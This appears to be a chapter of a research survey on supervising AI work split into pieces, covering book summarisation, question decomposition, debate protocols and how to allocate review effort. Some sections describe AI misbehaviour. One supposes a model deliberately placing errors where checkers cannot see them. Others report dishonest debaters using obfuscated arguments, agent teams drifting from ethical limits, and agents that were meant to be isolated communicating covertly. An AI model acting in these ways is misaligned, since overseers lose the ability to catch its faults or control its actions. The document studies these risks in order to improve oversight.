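In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied decomposition to summarizing books, which takes people a long time to supervise. Reading a book took a person over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. Judging or writing a summary of one small part took less than a fiftieth of that time.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary remained. At each step, the model also saw some earlier summaries from the same level. People trained it by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been asked to shorten, even if that text was a faulty summary.

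For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries from any single step, so a supervisor who looked only at the steps would have overrated the result.

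Some errors came from splitting the text into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only the surrounding passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A person checking the summary against that passage might have approved it. Splitting the text could also hide a theme that develops through many small details, because none seems important enough to include in the summary of its passage.

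Other errors appeared or grew worse as the model combined summaries. Readers most often complained that it confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. Wu and colleagues think combining summaries made this problem worse. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Mistakes in the lower summaries also made the higher ones harder to check, as people agreed less about quality when the text they were given was less coherent.

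In a small side experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether it helps to include the purpose of the result in the leaves' instructions. They used 100 questions about books and film scripts. The final text correctly answered 29 of them when every step included the question, while a general summary produced without it answered only 10. Both versions used the same procedure to divide the passages, and much of the gain therefore came from better instructions. The gain does not measure faults in the general summaries, though, since a short summary cannot include the answer to every question.

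Wu and colleagues suggested letting people consult the original book when judging the higher-level summaries, which would have added a form of whole-output check. They did not try it, partly because their model could process only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Many current models can process an entire novel at once, so there is now less reason to make each step depend on summaries alone.

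### The cost of keeping subquestions apart

Answering subquestions in isolation can also be useful, because a model that sees the whole question may settle on an answer early and then write reasoning to justify it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether separate subquestions make this less likely. They call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A supervisor who checks unfaithful reasoning may approve every step without learning what led to the answer.

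"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions with a model related to Claude 1.3. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them, but could see the original question throughout. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and then combined the answers.

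| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions together | Subquestions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when researchers put a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when a user suggested a wrong answer (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing subquestions barely reduced accuracy. Answering them separately reduced it by a further 3.8 points, with a drop on all four question sets. The model made errors in splitting the questions. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated an unanswerable subquestion instead of rewriting it. The 3.8 points are only a rough measure of the effect of these errors, because the two methods also used different prompts and wrote their subquestions in a different order.

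Answering the subquestions in separate contexts made the model much less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion, because those contexts did not contain the suggestion. The model could still see it when combining the answers, which may explain some of the remaining loss in accuracy.

If inserting a mistake into a step changes the answer, that step matters and is worth a supervisor's check. But the same sensitivity makes an undetected leaf error more likely to spoil the result. Even with separate subquestions, the answer stayed the same in about two-thirds of cases, perhaps because the model ignored the altered step or didn't need it.

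### Finding the faulty step

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed at Ought for finding why a divided process failed. The researchers ran the process on examples with known answers, examined the intermediate results whenever it failed, and repaired the step that seemed responsible.

One task was to report how well participants in medical trials had followed their assigned treatment. In the original process, one program tried to select the most relevant paragraph of a paper, and a language model then answered from that paragraph. This process got 53 per cent of 135 answers right. In 51 cases, four-fifths of the errors, the model answered that the paper did not mention the information, although it did. The selected paragraph did not contain the answer in any of the 51.

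The model had correctly reported what was in its paragraph, so a person checking only that step would have found no mistake. They would have needed to look at the rest of the paper to see the error. The selection step worked like a split here because it determined what information the next step received.

Reppert and colleagues then supplied the right paragraphs, and accuracy rose to 77 per cent. This added about 32 correct answers, fewer than the 51 errors they had traced to paragraph selection. Some of these cases must have had a second problem that appeared only after the first was fixed, unless the new paragraphs caused errors elsewhere. Repairing the step to which a failure was traced therefore may not prevent the failure. The other 23 per cent of answers were wrong even with the right paragraphs, so the answering step needed work too.

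In practice, a better selection program raised accuracy only to 61 per cent, or 70 per cent when the answering model was also given examples. Dividing the task further did not always help, since adding a step to remove irrelevant paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61 to 54 per cent.

The repair worked better on a simpler question, whether a trial had used a placebo. The original process got 14 of 48 trials wrong, and in every case the selection step had missed the clearest evidence. Reppert and colleagues had a model examine every paragraph and then combined the answers, which raised accuracy from 71 to 98 per cent. However, a keyword search for terms such as "placebo" reached 94 per cent. The more elaborate process was clearly better at describing the placebo, getting 65 per cent of 20 cases right, compared with 10 per cent for the keyword search.

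Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers, so they knew which runs to investigate. Someone supervising a system whose work is beyond human ability may not have those answers. The intermediate steps make an error easier to trace, but only once someone has a reason to suspect one.

Press and colleagues measured how often a model fails a question when it can answer all of the subquestions correctly. The model got about 40 per cent of these questions wrong. The errors must have come from working out which facts were needed or from putting them together. Reasoning step by step reduced this error rate, and having the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions reduced it further.

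### A million steps without an error

Leaf errors are easier to deal with when the split is already known. EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions. At the first level of nesting, GPT-3 got 66 per cent right when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it answered directly. At the third level, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent. Decomposition helped a lot, but one mistake was enough to make the final answer wrong.

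*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how far repeated attempts at each step can reduce this problem. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the 20 disks in the experiment required 1,048,575. Without voting among repeated attempts, a model could make at most about one error per 1.5 million steps to have an even chance of finishing.

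The system, called MAKER, asked for each step several times and let the answers vote. In one version of the rule, the first answer to receive *k* votes wins. A more reliable version keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead. Suppose that each vote is independently correct with probability *p*, and that all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. With the second rule, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

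(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

and the expected number of model calls is about *sk*/(2*p* − 1). The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle for a model that is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Lead needed to win (*k*) | Average calls per step | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 34% |
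| 4 | 4.1 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at any given step about 99 times less likely. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, and the total computation grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of 6 instead of 4 to be about as reliable, so each step would take 50% more computation.

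The system completed the whole puzzle correctly even with the simpler rule and *k* = 3. After the first three rounds of votes, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so nearly all the cost came from those first rounds. A few steps took many more rounds than the others, which suggests that errors at the same step were not fully independent. The system reduced this problem by "red-flagging", or discarding answers that showed signs of trouble.

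Voting cannot fix an error that most of the votes share. If a model is right less than half the time at some step and its wrong answers are the same, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. In the transit example, a hundred workers on design A could all agree on a lifetime, but their answer would still not match design B.

The Towers of Hanoi avoids this difficulty because there is a known way to divide it. Each step is a single move, a complete description of the disks is enough to work out the next move, and merging only requires putting the moves in order. The million-step result is therefore strong evidence that repeated sampling can control leaf errors, but the experiment did not test whether a model can find a good split or combine answers that involve judgement.

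### Whether most problems can be divided

In 2022, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most hard problems cannot be divided well enough for these schemes to work. He described his essay as deliberately one-sided and said his considered views were usually kinder. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders expect it to outperform real bureaucracies because every copy would sincerely try to help, but Wentworth thinks most real bureaucrats already try to, and that their organisations fail mainly because coordination and good interfaces are scarce.

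Wentworth also argued that businesses have tested the idea for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also a legal expert would usually write a better contract than the two together. Product designers and programmers have the same problem. Companies could make a lot of money by solving it, yet he sees no good general solution.

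Relay seemed to Wentworth to confirm this. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, players kept repeating work, and eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official account. But Goldhaber and Evans describe players who solved one puzzle by quickly building on each other's work, and say the results do not establish that relays are much less efficient. The total time for each puzzle was also short, so the low number of solutions is weak evidence for Wentworth's conclusion.

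Other researchers replied that an AI system differs from a company in ways that should help:

- Copies of one model could share the same aim, whereas employees often have competing interests. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people, most of whom want the company to succeed, still have plenty of coordination problems.
- Developers could work out a good protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but thought that people should test such protocols on humans first.
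- Repeated amplification could imitate an organisation far larger than any that exists. If each agent asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds correspond to about 2¹⁰⁰ agents. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

One of the critics had also predicted before Relay began that ten-minute turns would be almost hopeless for a difficult puzzle, because explaining partial work to a stranger takes so long. The poor results therefore did not make that critic more pessimistic about decomposition in general. Others pointed out that teams regularly do things no individual could. An engineer who shared Wentworth's doubts agreed that a team of ten can design a better product than one person, but only because its members constantly explain things to each other and develop overlapping knowledge. In this engineer's experience, the project would collapse if the team were replaced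 with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well, but he objects that aligning AI this way would require people to divide nearly every subproblem, and that one indivisible subproblem could spoil the whole. Amplification doesn't have to meet so demanding a standard during training, because each round only has to improve on what the model could do alone. The objection is stronger against a supervisor who wants to approve an answer because every part of it has passed a check. The Ought judges who saw only the words "kids" and "brats" were in that position, and judging the same quotations more carefully would not have told them how old the activists were.

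## Errors that are hidden or deliberate

The programmers whose mistakes appear in the AT&T and NASA fault records were trying to get their work right. They made mistakes where the work was confusing or information was missing, and had no reason to prefer mistakes that reviewers would overlook. An AI system under supervision might have such a reason, or its training might make such mistakes more likely without any intention on its part. In either case, the recorded fault shares are a poor guide to which errors will get past reviewers.

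### Honest and strategic errors

In the earlier example with an interface share of 20 per cent, 28 of every 100 mistakes got past the leaf checkers, and 20 of those were interface faults. Suppose that an AI model made these mistakes, and that its developers train it by rewarding work that the checkers approve. This discourages most component faults but no interface faults, because the checkers cannot see them. If training removes nine-tenths of the component faults, about 21 mistakes get through instead of 28, and 96 per cent of those 21 are interface faults.

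A model that deliberately chose where to err could favour the kinds of error that checkers miss, however rare those are among honest mistakes. Even if checkers always missed a kind that made up only 1 per cent of honest mistakes, all of the model's deliberate errors could be of that kind. The model's supervisor therefore needs to know how often the checks miss each kind of error, especially the kind they miss most, and not just the average over past faults.

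Most fault records also omit intent. The AT&T survey came closest, because it included changes that programmers knew were wrong when they submitted them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, rates incidents involving AI agents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to hide this.

### A long argument with one bad step

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found several weaknesses in the debate rules and designed remedies for most of them. For example, a dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but together suggested something false. This is an error in the merge, so they let the opponent challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion.

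Researchers studying debate had no remedy for the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument for a false conclusion in which almost every step is correct. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know there is a mistake somewhere, but neither knows where. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is not prime. A quick test can prove that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below a certain value and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but an honest debater can't reliably say which. Being able to do so would let them find the factors, and no known method is fast enough to do that for numbers this large.

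In a hypothetical argument of 1,024 steps, all of which must be right, exactly one is wrong. A debate that halves the argument each round reaches a single step after ten rounds. If the honest debater knows where the mistake is, ten rounds are enough to expose it, as in the debate about counting primes. If the debater has to guess which half to examine each time, the chance of reaching the wrong step is 1 in 1,024.

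Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. A judge who checks 20 of the 1,024 steps has a 2 per cent chance of finding the mistake. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one bad step, finding 20 good steps raises the probability that it is sound from 50 to only 50.5 per cent. The judge would have to check 512 steps to have an even chance of finding the mistake.

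The bad step could be an ordinary component fault, which anyone who examined that step could recognise. Debate and amplification are attractive because they avoid examining every step, and an obfuscated argument removes that advantage. Rejecting all long arguments would not solve the problem, because honest ones can look the same. In the physics experiments, two honest arguments had around 30 steps each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

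They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use the idea of robustness to design a new kind of debate. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false subclaim. It only has to give reasonable probabilities. The debate proceeds as follows:

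1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover can earn a small reward at this point, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
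4. A program draws one combination at random from those probabilities and works out whether the original claim would be true. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. If it differs in the other direction, the estimator gains.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with larger rewards.
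6. At the end, a person judges the last subclaim directly, and the rewards depend on how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold, and nobody can tell which one is false. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim then has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but there is no chance that all ten are. The prover has to continue with one subclaim, which is probably true, so the estimator's probability is too low by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover earns very little, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

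### Stable arguments

An honest prover can have the same difficulty. If its argument depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, a dishonest estimator can reject the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. The protocol therefore rewards an honest prover reliably only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cause only small changes in the probability of the conclusion. More exactly, if the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

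Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 200 of 300 studies do, so that at least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. If 50 chosen at random are wrong, each of the 200 has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the claim is certain to be false, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, one error chosen at random is enough to make it false, so ρ is 10.

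The main theorem has two parts. If an honest prover can answer all of its subclaims and split the question stably at each of *d* levels, its expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. For any prover strategy, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. Giving correct answers is therefore the prover's best strategy. The second part doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may cause the protocol to reject a true answer, but it doesn't let the prover gain by lying.

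The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on how much more it needs grows over eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split, so questions must divide into a few subclaims at a time. The proof also constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which a real supervisor would not have. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would still have to find one. The original preprint had an error in this theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and later became co-authors.

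### Objections, a successor and a first test

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's plain-language summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that the new protocol's stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be right. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both.

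She was also less sure than in 2020 that obfuscated arguments are easy to build for any claim. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The experiments therefore show that the problem can arise between human debaters, but not how often it would arise between AI systems.

In the same discussion, Irving also acknowledged that the estimator must have roughly the prover's knowledge, so the guarantee would not hold if the prover were a much stronger model. He added that consistent bias in the human judgements could undermine the method.

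*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The second debater either wins by showing that the first one's argument is too fragile, or picks a subclaim at random to examine. In the drug example, if most of the 300 studies do not support the drug, at least 50 of the 200 claimed to support it must be wrong, so a random pick among the 200 has at least a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim. If the first debater claimed only 151 supporting studies, a single wrong one would remove the majority, and the second debater would win by showing that the argument is too fragile.

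With three levels of splitting and a ρ of 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, so about 190 debates are enough for a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If each claim has 300 subclaims, checking every leaf would take 27 million judgements. Unlike the earlier theorem, this guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. This supports Barnes's objection, because it means cleverer rules of the same type could not efficiently check large arguments that need every step to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can verify.

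*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. The experiments used reading-comprehension questions and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models failed to learn. The smallest model's estimates stayed around 60 per cent accurate, its prover barely changed its behaviour, and subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

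Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, rather than to scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely reasons. They do not regard the result as a refutation, and they did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments. On debate more generally, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that it worked better than a single AI adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

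Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what the judge learns about other matters, because it usually has several acceptable statements to choose from. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show for an earlier form of debate that these small effects can add up over many rounds without reducing the debater's chance of winning. They propose comparing statements across rounds as well as checking each one, because a judge who only checked them separately would miss the pattern.

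### Teams that lose sight of ethical limits

A team of AI agents can also work competently towards a goal that its developers would not accept, even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents using the same model on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly studied its Claude models.

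In ten of the tasks, agents in a simulated consultancy emailed each other and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one task, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. A language model graded each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

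The other two tasks involved writing software, and a program scored the results. One was a news recommender that would get more views by promoting misinformation. The other was a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating fewer patients saved money but risked missing cases.

The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher ethics score means closer adherence to the principles, less misinformation or fewer missed cases.

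| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often than teams did, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. But refusals explain only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap for Opus 4.1. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents. The language model's scores showed a somewhat larger gap, with 0.42 for teams and 0.85 for single agents.

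With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, a news recommender, both became more cautious by the same amount, so the gap remained. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-Mini often failed to send e-mails in the right format. The results show that good behaviour in a single agent does not guarantee good behaviour in a team, but they do not show that teams are generally worse.

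Shen and colleagues read the logs to find out why the teams behaved differently. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, usually did the work without considering the proposal's purpose. This resembles the transit example, where the split left out the lifetime. A reviewer who checked a financial projection against its instructions would find nothing wrong, because the instructions didn't include the ethical limit.

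Some agents noticed a problem, but their warnings had no effect. In the consultancy, other agents ignored their e-mails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a plan that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the plan anyway. Reviewers generally ran existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

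These explanations come from reading logs, not from experiments that changed one cause at a time. Shen and colleagues also varied size, roles and connections across 90 simulated consultancies, but these changes made little difference to the gap. The tasks were chosen to set business goals against ethical ones, so the results cannot show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work.

The researchers knew which agents could contact each other, but real interfaces can differ from planned ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through a shared message board.

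## Where to put oversight effort

The best use of a supervisor's checking time depends on where most faults occur, how much harm each would do, and how hard each is to find. A few serious faults that are easy to catch can deserve attention before a large number of minor ones.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose a supervisor can check several locations in a piece of work, such as its components and its interfaces. A location contains *N* faults, and each uncaught fault does harm *s* on average. Checking a location with effort *e* catches a fraction 1 − exp(−*e*/*c*) of its faults. The constant *c* is the effort needed to catch about 63 per cent of them, so faults are harder to catch where *c* is higher.

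The harm that gets through at a location is *Ns* exp(−*e*/*c*), and a little more effort reduces it at a rate of (*Ns*/*c*) exp(−*e*/*c*) per unit. If this rate were higher at one location than at another, the supervisor could prevent more harm by moving effort there. At the best allocation, every location that gets any effort therefore has the same rate, λ. Solving for *e* gives

*e* = *c* ln(*Ns*/(λ*c*))

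The budget sets λ, because the efforts have to add up to the total available. A location gets no effort if its *Ns*/*c* is below λ.

In a made-up example, a project has 60 component faults that would each do 1 unit of harm and 40 interface faults that would each do 2. The value of *c* is 1 for components and 2 for interfaces, and the budget is 3 units of effort. Effort at first prevents harm at a rate of 60 per unit on components and 40 on interfaces, so the supervisor starts with components. After about 0.41 units, the rate for components has also fallen to 40. Interfaces then get two thirds of the remaining effort because their returns diminish half as fast, and they end up with 1.73 of the 3 units.

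| Case | Effort on components | Effort on interfaces | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Whole budget on components | 3 | 0 | 83.0 |
| Budget divided by number of faults | 1.8 | 1.2 | 53.8 |
| Best allocation | 1.27 | 1.73 | 50.5 |
| Best allocation, interface checks at half the cost | 1.36 | 1.64 | 30.9 |
| Best allocation, half the budget | 0.77 | 0.73 | 83.3 |
| Best allocation, only 10 component faults | 0.08 | 2.92 | 27.8 |

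Putting all the oversight effort into components is about as bad as losing half of it. Allocating effort in proportion to the number of faults is only slightly worse than the best allocation. Halving the effort each interface check takes makes a much bigger difference, cutting missed harm from about 50.5 to 30.9, even though interfaces then get slightly less total effort. Halving the effort each component check takes instead would reduce missed harm only to 37.5.

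These allocations assume that faults stay where they are. If an AI system chose where to make a deliberate error, the supervisor would want a single fault to do the same expected harm wherever the system put it. That would require about 2.46 units of effort on interfaces.

### Older versions of the model

The formula comes from the theory of searching for hidden objects. The exponential curve was already a standard assumption when de Guenin (1961) wrote *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, which describes it as fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for others.

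Software researchers later used it to divide testing time. Huang, Lo and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Allocation of Testing-Resource Considering Cost, Reliability, and Testing-Effort*, derive a similar logarithmic formula that weights each module by the importance of its faults. Pietrantuono (2020), in *On the testing resource allocation problem*, gives an example with five large components of a homeland-security system and hypothetical fault numbers. With 100 person-days, testers would find 366 of the 592 faults under the best allocation, 351 if they divided the time in proportion to component size, and 343 if they divided it equally. The best allocation gives a component with 102 faults less time than one with 78 (9.8 days against 14.7) because the first component's faults are harder to find.

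One extra defect can be a reason to check a module later. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) gives an example in which testers want to maximise the chance that the software works. They should start with module 1 if it has 24 defects and module 2 has 15, but with module 2 if module 1 has 25 defects and module 2 still has 15. This is because removing one defect from a module with many others hardly changes the chance that the software works.

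This literature offers little direct help with interfaces. Huang and colleagues assume that modules are independent and that testers examine each one separately. Pietrantuono surveyed 68 studies but excluded any on how to divide effort among unit, integration and system testing, the closest equivalent to choosing between components and interfaces. Researchers had used their method in practice in only seven of the 68 studies.

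### Evidence and guesses

Fault records give rough values of *N* for software that people wrote. The example's interface share of 40 per cent is within the range for large projects, but the share for AI agents varies much more with the definition. *N* should count only the faults that remain after earlier checks.

The values of *s* are mostly guesses. Interface faults at AT&T took about 1.3 times as long to fix as implementation faults, but repair time is a poor measure of harm. The value of *c* is even less certain. Studies of cross-system testing report how many mismatches a tool found, but not what share of all mismatches it found or how that share would grow with more effort.

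The exponential curve is an assumption, and it implies that enough effort will find every fault. When a checker lacks necessary information, as Ought's judges sometimes did, the supervisor should provide more information instead of more time.

Supervisors can replace some guesses with measurements as they work. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), people checked samples of AI predictions, and a program used the results to assign more human checks to the tasks that needed them. To reach the same accuracy as equal allocation, this method needed up to 22.7 per cent fewer human answers on artificial data, but only 4.5 per cent fewer in a real survey with 68 tasks. The smaller saving fits Pietrantuono's example, where the best allocation only slightly outperformed simple rules.

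Targeting checks well can matter more when one fault affects others. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system for checking artificial websites that developers use to train AI agents. It used earlier findings to direct later checks to the more likely kinds of defect. The system raised the share of tasks that agents could feasibly complete from 70.4 per cent with a single AI checker to 87.4 per cent, at nearly the same computing cost. It also scheduled repairs differently, so better-placed checks may explain only part of the gain.

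### When reviewers run short of time

Human checking time is already scarce in some companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer wanted engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 proposed code changes from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

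| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled. Reviewers were doing more work but commenting on a smaller share of the changes.

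Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. It could easily miss an interface fault, because developers may fix a mismatch between two services by changing the second service instead of reversing the change to the first. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output.

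Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. In the invented example, halving the budget in the same way gives components slightly more effort than interfaces, because component faults are easier to find. A supervisor with very little time should therefore start with components, but would miss far more harm than one with more time.

The timing of reviews also matters. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) considers an AI agent that works in stages while a person reviews its progress a fixed number of times. It assumes that the agent drifts further from the person's aim the longer it works alone, and that later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. Under these and other assumptions, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow as the work proceeds.

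Luo and Ding tested this by having AI models stand in for human reviewers and make three reviews over ten stages. On ten web-page tasks, reviews at stages 1, 3 and 6 gave an average quality score of 7.74 out of 10. Reviews at stages 2, 5 and 8 scored 7.56, a difference small enough to be chance, but required about 50 per cent more reading by their measure. Reviews at stages 1, 2 and 3 scored only 6.21, so early reviews were not enough by themselves. When agents wrote literature reviews for 40 papers, every schedule that included reviews scored between 4.86 and 5.06, and the main difference was how much the reviewer had to read.

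### Five places to check

When AI work is split into pieces, a supervisor can check the split, the assumptions passed to each worker, each worker's output, how the outputs are combined, and the finished whole.

| Place | What the checker needs to see | Most suitable checker |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The original question and every subtask | A person for the main split, with a model looking for omissions; a model for lower splits |
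| Assumptions passed down | The instructions for related subtasks, side by side | An automatic test for units, formats and limits; a model for other assumptions |
| Leaves | One subtask, its answer and the evidence for it | An automatic test or repeated model answers |
| Merge | All the answers, their assumptions and the combined result | A model for contradictions; a person for value judgements |
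| Whole output | The result, the original aim and an independent way to judge it | An automatic test if there is one; otherwise a person with help from a model |

Checking the split early can prevent a lot of wasted work. Mistakes in writing and dividing arguments contributed to most of the wrong rejections in Ought's film-review experiment, and Reppert and colleagues' process became much more accurate once its answering step received the right paragraphs. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to make AI agents safer, checking a plan before anyone carries it out can stop irreversible mistakes, but only if the full plan is available. If each split produces two subtasks, a question with 1,000 leaves takes 999 splits, so a person can usually check only those near the top.

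An AI checker may be too strict about how work is split. In a small pilot study, *VReAct* (2026), a model that judged plans for splitting questions rejected all five it was given, and the system then answered each question as a single task. That was probably the right choice, since the system performed badly when it did follow plans. But because the model rejected every plan, the study doesn't show whether it can tell a good plan from a bad one.

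Many of the assumptions passed down to workers are easy to check once they are compared. A program can confirm that two subtasks use the same units, and the round-trip tests of Spark and Hive found mismatches without a detailed specification. For less formal assumptions, an AI worker could restate its task and assumptions before starting, much as the incoming doctor does in I-PASS.

Reading code may find some interface faults that running it does not. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared code reading with two kinds of testing. Readers found more interface faults, while testers who worked from the specification found more control faults, which are mistakes in the order a program does things. Readers also gave the most accurate estimates of how many faults they had found, which would help a supervisor decide when to stop. Later experiments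 have ranked the methods differently.

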